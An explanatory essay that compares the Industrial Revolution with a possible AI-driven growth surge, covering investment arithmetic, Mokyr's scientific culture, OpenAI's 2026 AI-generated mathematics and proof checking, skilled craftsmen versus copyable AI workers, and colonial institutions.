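Railway share prices peaked two years before construction did. Investors had bought many shares by paying a small deposit and promising the rest in instalments, and companies kept collecting the instalments after prices collapsed. AI companies have made long commitments too. By mid-2026 the five hyperscalers had about $2.8 trillion of obligations that mostly did not count as debt, including about $1 trillion for data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Spending could therefore continue for some time after investors lost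 confidence. But AI chips may be obsolete in about five years, whereas a railway line remained useful for decades after its first owners lost their money.

### How much saving would 30% growth need?

Even a perfect financial system can only invest what people save. A simple formula, known to economists as the Harrod–Domar model, gives the growth rate that a given amount of saving can support:

*g* = *s*/*v* − *δ*

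Here *g* is the growth rate of output, and *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. The capital–output ratio, *v*, is the value of all buildings, machines and other capital divided by a year's output. The depreciation rate, *δ*, is the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

To see where the formula comes from, take an economy with output of 100 and capital of 300, so that *v* is 3. If people save 25% of output, they add 25 to the capital stock. If 5% of the old capital wears out, they lose 15. Capital rises by 10, or 3.3%, and output rises by the same percentage as long as *v* stays at 3. That is close to the world's recent growth rate.

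The same formula shows why Britain's higher investment did not bring very fast growth. At *v* = 3, raising the investment share from 6% to 12% adds only two percentage points to growth.

For explosive growth, it is easier to turn the formula around. The saving rate required is *s* = *v*(*g* + *δ*), which gives these results for growth of 30% a year:

| Capital–output ratio (*v*) | Depreciation (*δ*) | Saving rate needed (*s*) |
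|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 105% |
| 3 | 20% | 150% |
| 1 | 5% | 35% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 5% | about 25% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 25% |

With today's capital, people would have to save more than they produce. A single country could borrow the difference from abroad, but the world as a whole could not. Chips that last five years depreciate at roughly 20% a year, so an economy that relied heavily on them would need even more saving.

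One industry can still grow much faster than this, because it can draw on savings from the whole economy. AI investment is doing so now. But if the four companies' spending kept rising by 84% a year while US income grew by 5%, their spending would exceed a quarter of US income within five years. Before then, either AI spending would have to slow or the rest of the economy would have to grow much faster.

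### What would have to change about capital

At an ordinary saving rate of 25%, growth of 30% a year needs a capital–output ratio of about 0.7. Each $100,000 of capital would have to support about $140,000 of output a year, up from about $33,000 now.

This may be possible mainly because AI could do work that now needs people. Adding machines without adding workers normally brings smaller and smaller gains. A second computer on a clerk's desk, for example, adds little because there is still only one clerk. If the computer could do the clerk's job, each additional one would add another worker's output. A $100,000 set of chips that did work worth $140,000 a year would meet the requirement. However, the price of that work might fall once many companies owned the same chips, which would push the ratio back up.

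Cheaper equipment would have a similar effect. If robots and AI systems halved the cost of building a factory, the same output would need half as much saving. Longer operating hours would help too. A machine that now runs 40 hours a week could run for 168, or 4.2 times as long, and if output rose in step, a capital-to-output ratio of 3 would fall to about 0.7. But machines wear out sooner when they run all the time, and houses, roads and power lines, which make up much of the world's capital, are already in use day and night.

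Construction delays matter much more when growth is fast. The formula assumes that new capital starts producing immediately. If a data centre takes two years to build in an economy growing at 30% a year, the savings that paid for it came from an economy 41% smaller than the one it opens in. People would have to save about 42% of output instead of 25% to support the same growth. A two-year wait for a grid connection could therefore be as great an obstacle as a shortage of investors.

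If capital did become this productive, AI companies might need little outside finance. A firm whose equipment produced 1.4 times its cost each year would need to reinvest about a quarter of its output to grow by 30% a year. With few wages to pay, it could do that from profits, as the mill owners did. Banks and bond investors have more influence over the pace now, while companies are buying equipment that has not yet earned such returns.

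## How much did scientific culture matter?

More saving buys more machines, but growth fades unless people keep inventing better ones. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks Europeans kept inventing better machines because, in the centuries before industrialization, a small educated elite came to believe that studying nature could improve farming, mining and manufacturing, and that people should publish what they discovered. Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress".

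### How science and technology fed each other

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which describes regularities in nature and explains why something works, and prescriptive knowledge, which consists of the instructions, drawings and recipes for making it work. Brewers, for example, followed recipes for centuries without knowing that yeast is alive.

Inventors before the Industrial Revolution mostly knew that something worked but not why, according to *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the prize. They could not easily tell a promising improvement from a hopeless one, so some spent years on perpetual motion or making gold. Income per person in England and Sweden hardly grew between 1300 and 1700, despite windmills and the printing press.

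The steam engine is Mokyr's example of how this changed. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) traces it back to 1643, when Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure. Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump, and Denis Papin built a model steam engine. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder and condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down.

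Technology helped science in turn. Early microscopes gave blurred images with false colours. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister designed a lens that largely corrected this, which let biologists see bacteria clearly. Mokyr argues that this feedback between science and technology kept progress going, whereas earlier bursts of invention had died out.

People are also more likely to accept an invention if they know why it works. In the nineteenth century, the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when hospital staff washed their hands. He could not explain why, and many colleagues rejected his advice. He might have persuaded them sooner if he could have shown them the bacteria that caused the deaths.

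### Why Europe?

Mokyr begins his explanation of why this happened in Europe with the Republic of Letters, a network of scholars who exchanged letters and books across borders from about 1500. Members built reputations by publishing discoveries that others could test. This gave them a reason to share their knowledge, whereas a craftsman often earned more by keeping a method secret.

Political fragmentation protected the network. A ruler could silence a thinker only within his own borders, and a neighbouring ruler might welcome the exile. John Locke lived in the Netherlands from 1683 to 1689, out of the English Crown's reach. States also competed for talented people. But fragmentation also brought frequent war. By Mokyr's count, Europe had only 60 to 70 years without a major conflict between 1500 and 2000. Fragmentation alone was not enough, since eighteenth-century India was also politically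 divided. In Mokyr's view, Europe was unusual in combining many governments with a single community of scholars.

During the eighteenth century, people in this community increasingly tried to apply systematic knowledge to production, an effort Mokyr calls the Industrial Enlightenment. Writers described trades in encyclopedias, lecturers demonstrated pumps to paying audiences, and manufacturers met natural philosophers in societies such as Birmingham's Lunar Society. Mokyr adds that Britain was first to achieve sustained growth because it also had many artisans and engineers who could turn designs into working products.

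### McCloskey and the dignity of commerce

Deirdre McCloskey, another economic historian, also gives ideas the main role, but not the same ideas as Mokyr. McCloskey (2021), in *Institutions Matter, But Not as Much as Neo-institutionalists Believe*, argues that people in the Dutch Republic, and later in Britain, stopped looking down on those who traded and invented, a change she calls the Bourgeois Revaluation. In her account, liberalism then gave ordinary people permission to try new things without a master's consent. Her theory requires a whole society that lets its members innovate, even if they only open a hairdressing salon, whereas Mokyr's requires a few thousand people who care about natural philosophy.

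She compares decent institutions to oxygen, which people need to live but which does not explain why a particular person exists. Like other critics of North and Weingast, she holds that English property was already secure before 1688. She also argues that the gains from better allocation of resources are too small to explain modern incomes. Real income per person has risen by about 3,000% since 1776, while she estimates that enclosure raised national income by 2%. She concludes that it would take 1,500 such improvements to account for the rise.

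That figure is far too high, because she adds gains that should compound. About 170 successive gains of 2% multiply income thirtyfold, or about one gain every year and a half between 1776 and 2021. Her point holds against any single reform, but not against a steady stream of modest improvements, which is what Mokyr's feedback between science and technology would produce.

McCloskey also accuses her opponents of making their theory true by definition when they count ideas as "informal institutions". Her own theory has a similar problem. She accepts that China and Singapore grew without full liberty because their governments let people make money. That permission is an institution, even if it began as an idea.

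### Counting readers, members and words

Culture is hard to measure, so researchers count things that may reflect it. In *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015), Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a French Enlightenment reference work that described manufacturing processes as well as philosophy. The publisher's records show how many copies of a late-1770s edition went to each French city. Squicciarini and Voigtländer compared each city's number of subscribers per inhabitant with its later growth.

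Cities with more subscribers grew faster after French industrialization began, but not before, which suggests that subscribers didn't simply live in towns that had always grown quickly. More literate places were richer, but they did not grow faster. This contrast supports Mokyr's emphasis on a small elite over the education of the average worker. A survey of French firms from the 1840s also supports it, since the advantage of cities with more subscribers was concentrated in industries that used new technology.

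However, the *Encyclopédie* was expensive, and towns with many buyers may also have had ambitious merchants, good connections to Paris or other advantages that the study could not fully separate from an interest in science. France was also catching up with Britain, so the study is better evidence that educated elites helped places adopt industrial technology than that they were necessary for inventing it.

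Membership in learned societies is another measure of scientific culture. Francesco Cinnirella, Erik Hornung and Julius Koschnick (2022), in *Flow of Ideas*, located about 3,300 members of German economic societies, which spread practical knowledge from the late eighteenth century onward. Regions with more members had more patent holders and more exhibitors at world's fairs a century later. They also had more skilled mechanical workers by the mid-nineteenth century, which suggests how the effect could have lasted so long. But people probably founded and joined societies where interest in improvement was already high, so the societies may have caused only part of the difference.

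*Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress in the Run-up to the Industrial Revolution* (2023), by Ali Almelhem, Murat Iyigun and colleagues, measures the culture more directly. They used software to sort by topic 173,031 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900, and measured how much each used the language of progress. The vocabularies of science and religion began to separate in the seventeenth century. Scientific works became more oriented towards progress during the Enlightenment, but the language of progress was especially strong in works about industry, particularly those that combined science with political economy.

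This fits Mokyr's claim that practical uses of science mattered. It also partly fits McCloskey's, because a book that praises industry may reflect respect for manufacturers as much as faith in science. Books record only the views of people who published, and those writers may have praised progress because they could already see it. The language began to change in the seventeenth century, before income growth sped up, so eighteenth-century growth is less likely to have prompted the change. But if English productivity began rising around 1600, as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, some progress was already under way when the language began to change.

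### Wigmakers and the long wait after Newton

The same date is a problem for any claim that science started English growth. England's leading scientific society, the Royal Society, first met in 1660, and Isaac Newton published his laws of motion in 1687. Mokyr can reply that he is explaining why growth continued, but the acceleration after 1760 came more than seventy years after Newton's book. The Academy's chart shows no effect of Newton's laws by 1700, but thirteen years was too short for a fair test.

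Some of the most important inventors also knew little science. Richard Arkwright, who made a fortune from cotton-spinning machinery, had been a barber and wigmaker. James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, was a weaver. Neither needed a theory of motion to build a machine that spun several threads at once. The economic historian Robert Allen studied 79 leading inventors and found that about half had some link to Enlightenment science. These links were common among inventors in steam power but rare in textiles, the industry that led early industrialization.

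Mokyr's defenders answer that the Enlightenment spread methods as well as theories. In the 1750s the engineer John Smeaton built model water wheels and changed one feature at a time. He found that a wheel fed from above was about twice as efficient as one pushed from below, though he had no adequate theory of how water flows. This is a good example of scientific habits improving production. But if every careful craftsman counts as scientific, no inventor could be evidence against Mokyr's theory.

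The case that industrialization needed a scientific culture to start is therefore weak. Scientific culture more plausibly kept growth from stopping, especially after about 1850, when industries such as electricity and synthetic dyes relied directly on science.

### What AI inherits

AI systems learn from a large part of the written record, including science and practical instructions. Someone in 1750 who wanted to connect a craft problem with a scientific finding had to know that both existed and where to read about them. An AI system can search for such connections in seconds. It can also work on a problem whether or not society honours inventors, although the people who run it still choose the problems.

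The Republic of Letters stored knowledge, but its members also checked each other's claims, decided whom to believe and spread the results. Mathematics became a test of how much of this work AI could replace when, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

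Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, puts it at about a third.

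OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722 because of a sign error, which invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. But these counts include only errors found in the first few days, so we can't tell from them how many remain.

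### Where a proof checker can replace trust

When the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, readers no longer need to trust that its author was careful. This is a large change for long proofs. In 2013, the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It eventually ran to more than 500 pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that it passed a formal check in November 2026. During another formalization project, the startup Axiom Math said it had found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers.

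Checking mathematical proofs has also become fast enough that it need not hold up discovery for long. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers, and by November the company said they could do it in 30 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

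Lean cannot check whether the code states the theorem that people meant to prove. An expert can easily judge this when the statement is short. One of the October manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. But four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had confirmed for the whole collection that the formal statements matched the original problems.

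The written proof can also differ from the one that passed the check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a study of the Navier–Stokes solution led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that one step in the written proof states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem may be correct, but a mathematician who studies the written proof to learn the method could be learning an argument that nobody has verified.

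A proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee said a colleague could not follow the October paper on one of his favourite problems, and that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He adds that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

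If they do, Mokyr's feedback could run with much less human understanding. This is easier to imagine in mathematics than in other fields, because no program can tell from a written argument alone whether a drug is safe or a battery will last ten years. Someone has to run a trial, measure the result and report it honestly, and others have to be able to repeat it. Even a correct finding might meet the same resistance as Semmelweis's advice if doctors or regulators had no reason to believe it.

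### Secrecy in the laboratories

Mokyr's conditions for innovation include a competitive market for ideas in which no one has too much power. AI laboratories compete fiercely, but other researchers cannot examine or run their unreleased models. OpenAI published the October papers under an open licence and keeps a public record of corrections. But it released prompts for only ten results and did not publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

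This matters little for a theorem with a sound formal proof, because anyone can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. It matters more for claims about how good and how cheap AI research has become. OpenAI's 372 groups of results from 4,000 problems give an apparent success rate of about 9%, but OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt should count as unverified until others can use the model (reported in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Anyone forecasting an AI takeoff from such results needs to know how good and how cheap the research is, which outsiders can't yet verify.

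Science has a long history of secrecy. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, which let him claim priority without revealing the law until two years later. In September 2026 OpenAI similarly said its model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it didn't name them, so unlike Hooke it didn't commit itself to particular answers.

On 26 October the company said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Withholding a proof can prevent confusion if the proof is wrong, but it also leaves five people to do work that thousands could share.

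AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians and physicists formed after OpenAI approached some of its members for advice, has tried to adapt the old norms. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the rule that authors should understand, verify and take responsibility for their proofs. The group asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It cannot enforce this, and a laboratory that uses its own discoveries to build better AI would have less need for outside readers.

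AI laboratories may still need outsiders' ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work on Navier–Stokes, and that OpenAI denies this. Whatever happened in that case, researchers who fear losing credit have a reason to keep early ideas to themselves, whereas the Republic of Letters relied on people sending unfinished work to strangers.

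## Were skilled workers the bottleneck, and do copyable AI workers remove it?

The wigmaker Richard Arkwright could not build his spinning machine alone. A watchmaker, John Kay, made the delicate parts, and an instrument maker in Warrington lent him a smith and a watch-tool maker for the heavier ones. Later mill owners relied on the same trades. When Bissett and Co. insured a textile mill for £2,950 in 1799, the contract listed £350 of "millwright's work" (the wheels and shafts that delivered power) and £950 of "clockmaker's work" (the machines).

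*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) argues that Britain's lead rested largely on its supply of skilled craftsmen. If so, industry could grow only as fast as people learned these trades, which took years. A company that has trained an AI model can start another copy in minutes, so an AI takeoff might avoid this bottleneck.

### Why machines needed craftsmen

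Some early machines, such as the spinning jenny, were simple enough for any competent carpenter to build. Arkwright's water frame was harder because its rollers, spindles and gears had to fit together precisely, and nobody yet had machine tools that could turn out identical parts.

Steam engines were harder still. James Watt built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its cylinder fitted badly. He made little progress until 1774, when he moved to Matthew Boulton's metalworks in Birmingham. The ironmaster John Wilkinson then supplied cylinders that were accurate enough.

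France had better theory than Britain, including a 1790 textbook that covered steam engines better than anything available in English. The French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a slide rest, which holds the cutting tool steady, about forty years before the English engineer Henry Maudslay did, but nobody in France developed it further. Kelly and colleagues think France had too few skilled metalworkers to turn such ideas into usable technology.

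Britain also ran short of skilled workers. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that cotton mills had lured away so many of London's clockmakers and instrument makers that hardly any remained for ordinary work. Boulton and Watt lost millwrights to rival firms and delivered engines late. They responded by making engines in standard sizes, keeping spare parts and dividing the work into narrower tasks. These changes partly substituted for skill, although the firm still employed some of the best craftsmen in Europe.

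### How masters passed on their skill

Much of this skill was tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. A furnaceman had to keep a large furnace evenly hot for days. He learned this by working beside someone who already could, and because coal varied from place to place, part of what he learned was specific to the local coal.

In *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (2018), de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr model how such knowledge spread from person to person before industrialization. They argue that Europe gained an advantage over regions where people learned mainly within extended families or clans. European guilds, and the custom of working as a journeyman for other masters after an apprenticeship, let young workers learn from people outside their family.

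England's guilds had become weak by the late seventeenth century. Kelly and colleagues see this as a further advantage, because growing trades could take on apprentices quickly. The two arguments are compatible, since guilds may have spread skill better than clans did, and an open market in apprenticeships may have spread it better still.

### Did skill decide where industry grew?

Kelly and colleagues tested their argument across England's 41 counties. No census recorded how many mechanics each county had before mills spread, so they used the 1851 census to count the mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 and over who were born in each county. Most of these men began training in the 1790s. They then compared this measure with the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831.

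Mechanical skill, low wages and access to markets explained about 70% of the variation between counties. The estimates imply that a county with a 10% larger share of mechanics had about a 21% larger share of men in textiles, while a county with 10% higher farm wages in the 1760s had about a 44% smaller share of men in textiles. Kelly and colleagues attribute the wage effect to poor soil, which pushed people out of farming and into manufacturing. The wage effect counts against the theory that high wages drove British employers to adopt machines.

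Literacy, local banks and distance from coal explained little. Gloucestershire, the leading woollen county in the mid-eighteenth century, had few mechanics and lost the industry to West Yorkshire. In trades that had hardly mechanized, such as shoemaking and woodworking, the supply of mechanics made no difference, as the theory predicts.

By the 1790s, however, mills could already have been attracting or training mechanics, so Kelly and colleagues predicted each county's supply of skill from the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780. Fees should have been lower where many masters competed for apprentices. Using these predictions raised the estimated effect of skill by about half but more than doubled its margin of error. The fees were also a rough guide, since fees and latitude together explained less than a quarter of the variation in skill.

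Another problem for the skills explanation is that counties with more watchmakers, gunsmiths and locksmiths in the 1851 data did not have noticeably more textile workers. Kelly and colleagues reply that former watch-tool makers and millwrights had trained many of the men who later called themselves mechanics. That is plausible, but men in counties with many mills were also more likely to call themselves mechanics. The sample of 41 counties is also too small to rule out a role for banks, which Heblich and Trew found when they compared more than 10,000 parishes.

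Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) reached the same main conclusions in the published version. Their evidence is about where in England industry grew, and it is weaker on whether Britain could have industrialized with fewer craftsmen. The historians Berg and Hudson doubt that skill was the original cause. They argue that British artisans were responding to Atlantic markets built on slavery and Caribbean plantations, and that without those markets the artisans' skills would have been more limited and less important. Demand may have drawn people into skilled trades while a shortage of masters limited how many could enter.

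### Britain's failed ban on emigration

British governments tried to stop rivals from acquiring these skills. Between 1695 and 1799, Parliament passed ten major laws against the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery, according to Jeremy (1973) in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*. An act of 1749 made it a crime to entice any manufacturing worker abroad. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal, warned of penalties for shipping abroad the machines, tools, models or plans used to make cotton, steel or iron goods.

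A smuggled machine was little use without someone who understood it. A spinning mule, a machine for spinning fine yarn, reached Philadelphia from England in 1783. Joseph Hague had already built a spinning jenny there, but he could not assemble the mule.

Rivals therefore recruited British workers. French manufacturers or their agents visited British workshops, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offered high wages. Samuel Slater decided to leave Derbyshire after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a machine builder, and went on to spin cotton in Rhode Island. About 1,000 British artisans moved to France in the eighteenth century, according to *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon 2023). William Cockerill, a Lancashire worker, settled in Belgium, where his family's business employed more than 2,000 people by the late 1830s.

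Jeremy (1977) finds in *Damming the Flood* that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the remaining controls on machinery in 1843.

Before it did so, engineers and manufacturers argued to parliamentary committees about what foreigners needed to copy British machines. Maudslay and other London engineers thought the French could work from drawings in encyclopedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow said a copyist needed a full-size machine, not just drawings or a model. The Manchester millwright William Fairbairn said the French already had English machines but "have failed in setting them to work". Jeremy thinks Maudslay judged foreigners by his own exceptional abilities. Drawings became more useful once a country had precision tools and some mechanics who knew the basic technology.

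### How Japan learned from books

Technical manuals are an older way to copy skill, because one engineer can write a manual for thousands of readers. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) tests whether countries needed such books in their own language to adopt British technology. The researchers searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of the books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

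Ishikawa Masatatsu, who established Japan's first cotton mill, had to wait a year for an English book on spinning to be translated into Dutch. He could read Dutch, and translating such books into Japanese was not yet practical. His mill opened in 1867, eleven years after a local lord hired him as an adviser.

Japanese did not have words for many of the things these books described, so government translators created new words from familiar Chinese characters. They called the telegraph *denshin*, for example, which combines the characters for "electric" and "message". The government published dictionaries so that translators would use the same terms, and it paid for many of the translations. Private publishers had less reason to pay for translations, since a rival could paraphrase one and sell it. By 1890 Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French.

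Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and around 60% by 1896. Japan had opened to trade 25 years before this rise began and had completed most of its major reforms by 1875, so neither the opening nor the reforms explain the timing well.

To test the role of books more directly, Juhász and colleagues compared the wording of each industry's English manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. A close match suggests that the industry could gain a lot from British inventions. In Japan, industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points faster. The pattern appeared only after the books did, and it was absent in poor regions without such books.

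Juhász and colleagues conclude that affordable access to technical knowledge, which usually meant books in the local language, was necessary but not sufficient for modern manufacturing to spread. Japan's success alone is limited evidence that such access was necessary, and Japan was unusual in other ways. By 1890 it had enrolled about 91% of boys in elementary school, and its government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers. A Japanese purchasing agent had said the country needed "a live machine", meaning an instructor, along with each actual machine. If the instructors helped most in the same industries as the books did, the study cannot fully separate their effects.

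### Did factories replace skill?

Some economists think early factories mainly reduced the need for skill. VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* describes the evidence for this view. Factories took work from artisans' workshops, and workers rioted and broke machines that they feared would make their skills worthless. The column's research team classified more than 2.6 million English male workers by skill to test this view. Kelly and colleagues cite this research as linking the spread of steam engines to growth in skilled labour.

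Machines could replace some skills while making others scarcer. A mill owner could replace experienced hand spinners with women and children on low wages, but he needed mechanics to build and repair the machines. An industry in which most workers needed little training could therefore depend on a few hundred mechanics for its growth. AI could have a similar effect if it replaced office workers long before it replaced the technicians who make chips.

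### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose each master trains one apprentice every seven years, and every apprentice becomes a master. The number of masters then doubles every seven years, growing about 10% a year before anyone retires or dies. If each master trains two apprentices at a time, growth rises to 17%. At the slower rate, a trade with 1,000 masters would need 77 years to reach two million.

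Now suppose a company has trained an AI model that can do the work of a design engineer, and it owns 100,000 chips. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Assume that each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second when it serves many copies together, and that each copy needs 50 tokens a second, roughly fifteen times the speed at which people talk. The company can then run

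100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000,000 copies at once.

If the copies work 168 hours a week, they put in as many hours as 8.4 million people working 40 hours.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a larger model generates 100 tokens a second on each chip, the company can run 200,000 copies. If the model also needs ten times as many tokens to finish a job because many of its attempts fail, the company gets a hundredth of the original output. That would still be the equivalent of tens of thousands of engineers, without the company having to train any of them individually.

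OpenAI's mathematics project used this advantage on roughly 4,000 problems. A university would have had to train that many new mathematicians before it could put a different one on each problem.

Improvements also spread faster among AI workers. A company can give an improvement to every copy of its model as soon as it replaces the old version, while a master who discovered a better way to cut gears had to teach it to people one by one.

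### What would still be scarce

Copying removes the delay of training each worker, but the copies still need computing power. Once every chip is busy, a company can add copies only if it gets more chips or uses them more efficiently. If the number of chips grows by 50% in a year and better software halves the computing power each copy needs, the number of copies triples. That growth is far faster than apprenticeship allowed, but it depends on factories, memory and electricity that are already in short supply. The company may also need the same chips to train the next model.

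Physical work is a tighter limit. If a new power plant took 40 weeks of design and paperwork and then 60 weeks of construction, it would still take 60 weeks even if AI did the first part instantly. Electricians, welders and machine technicians learn partly on the job, much as millwrights did, so a boom in data centres could leave builders short of them. Robots could eventually do some of this work. Their software would be easy to copy, but someone would have to manufacture each robot's motors, joints and sensors.

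An AI model may also lack knowledge specific to a workplace. For example, published steelmaking manuals won't mention that one plant's furnace runs hot on humid days. If the operators have never written this down, the first copy in the plant may need something like an apprenticeship, learning from sensors and practice instead of a master. Once it has recorded what it learned, a thousand other copies can use the record. Tacit knowledge would then slow the first use of AI in each workplace more than its later expansion.

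Early nineteenth-century artisans resisted teaching foreigners because they knew that sharing their skills would eventually lower their own wages. Employees whose firm asks them to explain their work to an AI system could reasonably fear the same.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas a careless master could pass on a bad habit to only a few apprentices. If two independent inspectors each miss 5% of faults, both will miss only 0.25%. Two copies of one model may miss nearly the same faults, so a second inspection could still leave close to 5% undetected. A company can reduce this problem by using different models, giving the copies different information or testing the product physically. But models trained on similar data may still miss the same faults, and physical tests take time.

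Human supervision could become the scarcest skill. If each of the two million copies produced work that needed five minutes of human review a day, the company would need almost 21,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. It would need far fewer where software can test the results, as a proof checker does in mathematics, or where errors do so little harm that reviewers can check only a sample. Reviewing a bridge design or a drug trial requires people who have learned what can go wrong, often by doing junior work that AI might take over. If the number of such reviewers grew by 10% in a year, as under apprenticeship, while the number of copies tripled, the review time available per copy would fall by almost two-thirds.

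## Do institutions cause growth or accompany it?

In the decade to 1995, the rating firm Political Risk Services scored countries from 0 to 10 (safest) on how safe investors' property was from government seizure. Chile averaged 7.8 and Nigeria 5.6. Chile was also more than eleven times as rich. Among 64 former European colonies, these scores account for about half of the variation in income per head.

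Secure property rights may have accompanied Chile's growth rather than caused it. Rich countries can afford better courts, and schooling or climate could produce both wealth and restrained governments. The people who score countries' institutions may also give rich countries higher scores because they expect them to have good institutions. All of these would make the effect of institutions on growth look larger than it is. Random errors in the scores would make it look smaller, because they weaken the measured correlation.

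The debate North and Weingast began about England after 1688 concerns one country where many things changed at once. Comparing dozens of countries gives more cases, but researchers still need a way to separate cause from effect.

### Settler deaths as an instrument

A lottery can solve this kind of problem. Suppose a college wants to know whether an evening course raises wages. People who enrol may be more ambitious than people who don't, so comparing their wages is misleading. If the college allocates places by lottery, it can compare all the winners with all the losers. Say half of the winners attend, none of the losers do, and winners earn £100 a month more on average. Since only half of the winners took the course, it must have raised the pay of those who attended by about £200 a month. Economists call the lottery an instrument, because it changes who takes the course and affects wages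 in no other way.

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) used the death rates that European settlers would have faced in each colony as a substitute for randomly assigning institutions. The three shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics.

"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" makes an argument in four steps. First, malaria and yellow fever kept Europeans out of some colonies. In 1792–93, 72% of the Sierra Leone Company's European settlers died within a year. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as a place to send convicts because too many would die, and the government sent them to Australia instead. Second, Europeans who settled in large numbers tried to recreate the property rights and limits on government they knew at home. Where few settled, colonial powers set up "extractive" states, such as the Belgian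 Congo, whose main purpose was to take wealth out. Third, these institutions outlasted independence. Fourth, they still affect how rich each country is.

The calculation works like the one for the evening course. If Europeans died ten times as often in one colony as in another, the deadlier colony scores on average about 1.4 points lower today on protection from seizure. Its income per head is about 73% lower, a difference of about 1.32 in the natural logarithm. If the death rates affected income only through institutions, each point of protection raises the logarithm of income by 1.32 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.94.

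That is the main estimate. A simple comparison of scores and incomes gives 0.52. Moving from Nigeria's score to Chile's, a gain of 2.2 points, would make a country about three times as rich by the simple comparison and nearly eight times as rich by the settler-mortality estimate. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the larger figure as an upper bound, because some of the gap between the two scores may be error. The table shows how the estimate changes with the sample. The last column is calculated from their figures.

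| Former colonies compared | Number | Effect of one point (standard error) | Income ratio for a 2.2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.94 (0.16) | 7.9 |
| All, allowing for differences between continents | 64 | 0.98 (0.30) | 8.6 |
| Without the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 60 | 1.28 (0.36) | 16.7 |
| Without Africa | 37 | 0.58 (0.10) | 3.6 |

The effect is positive in every row, but its size is much less certain. Outside Africa it is only slightly larger than the simple comparison suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues think the full-sample estimate is larger because errors in the scores shrink the simple comparison but not their estimate. It could also be larger because settler deaths are linked to income in ways unrelated to property rights.

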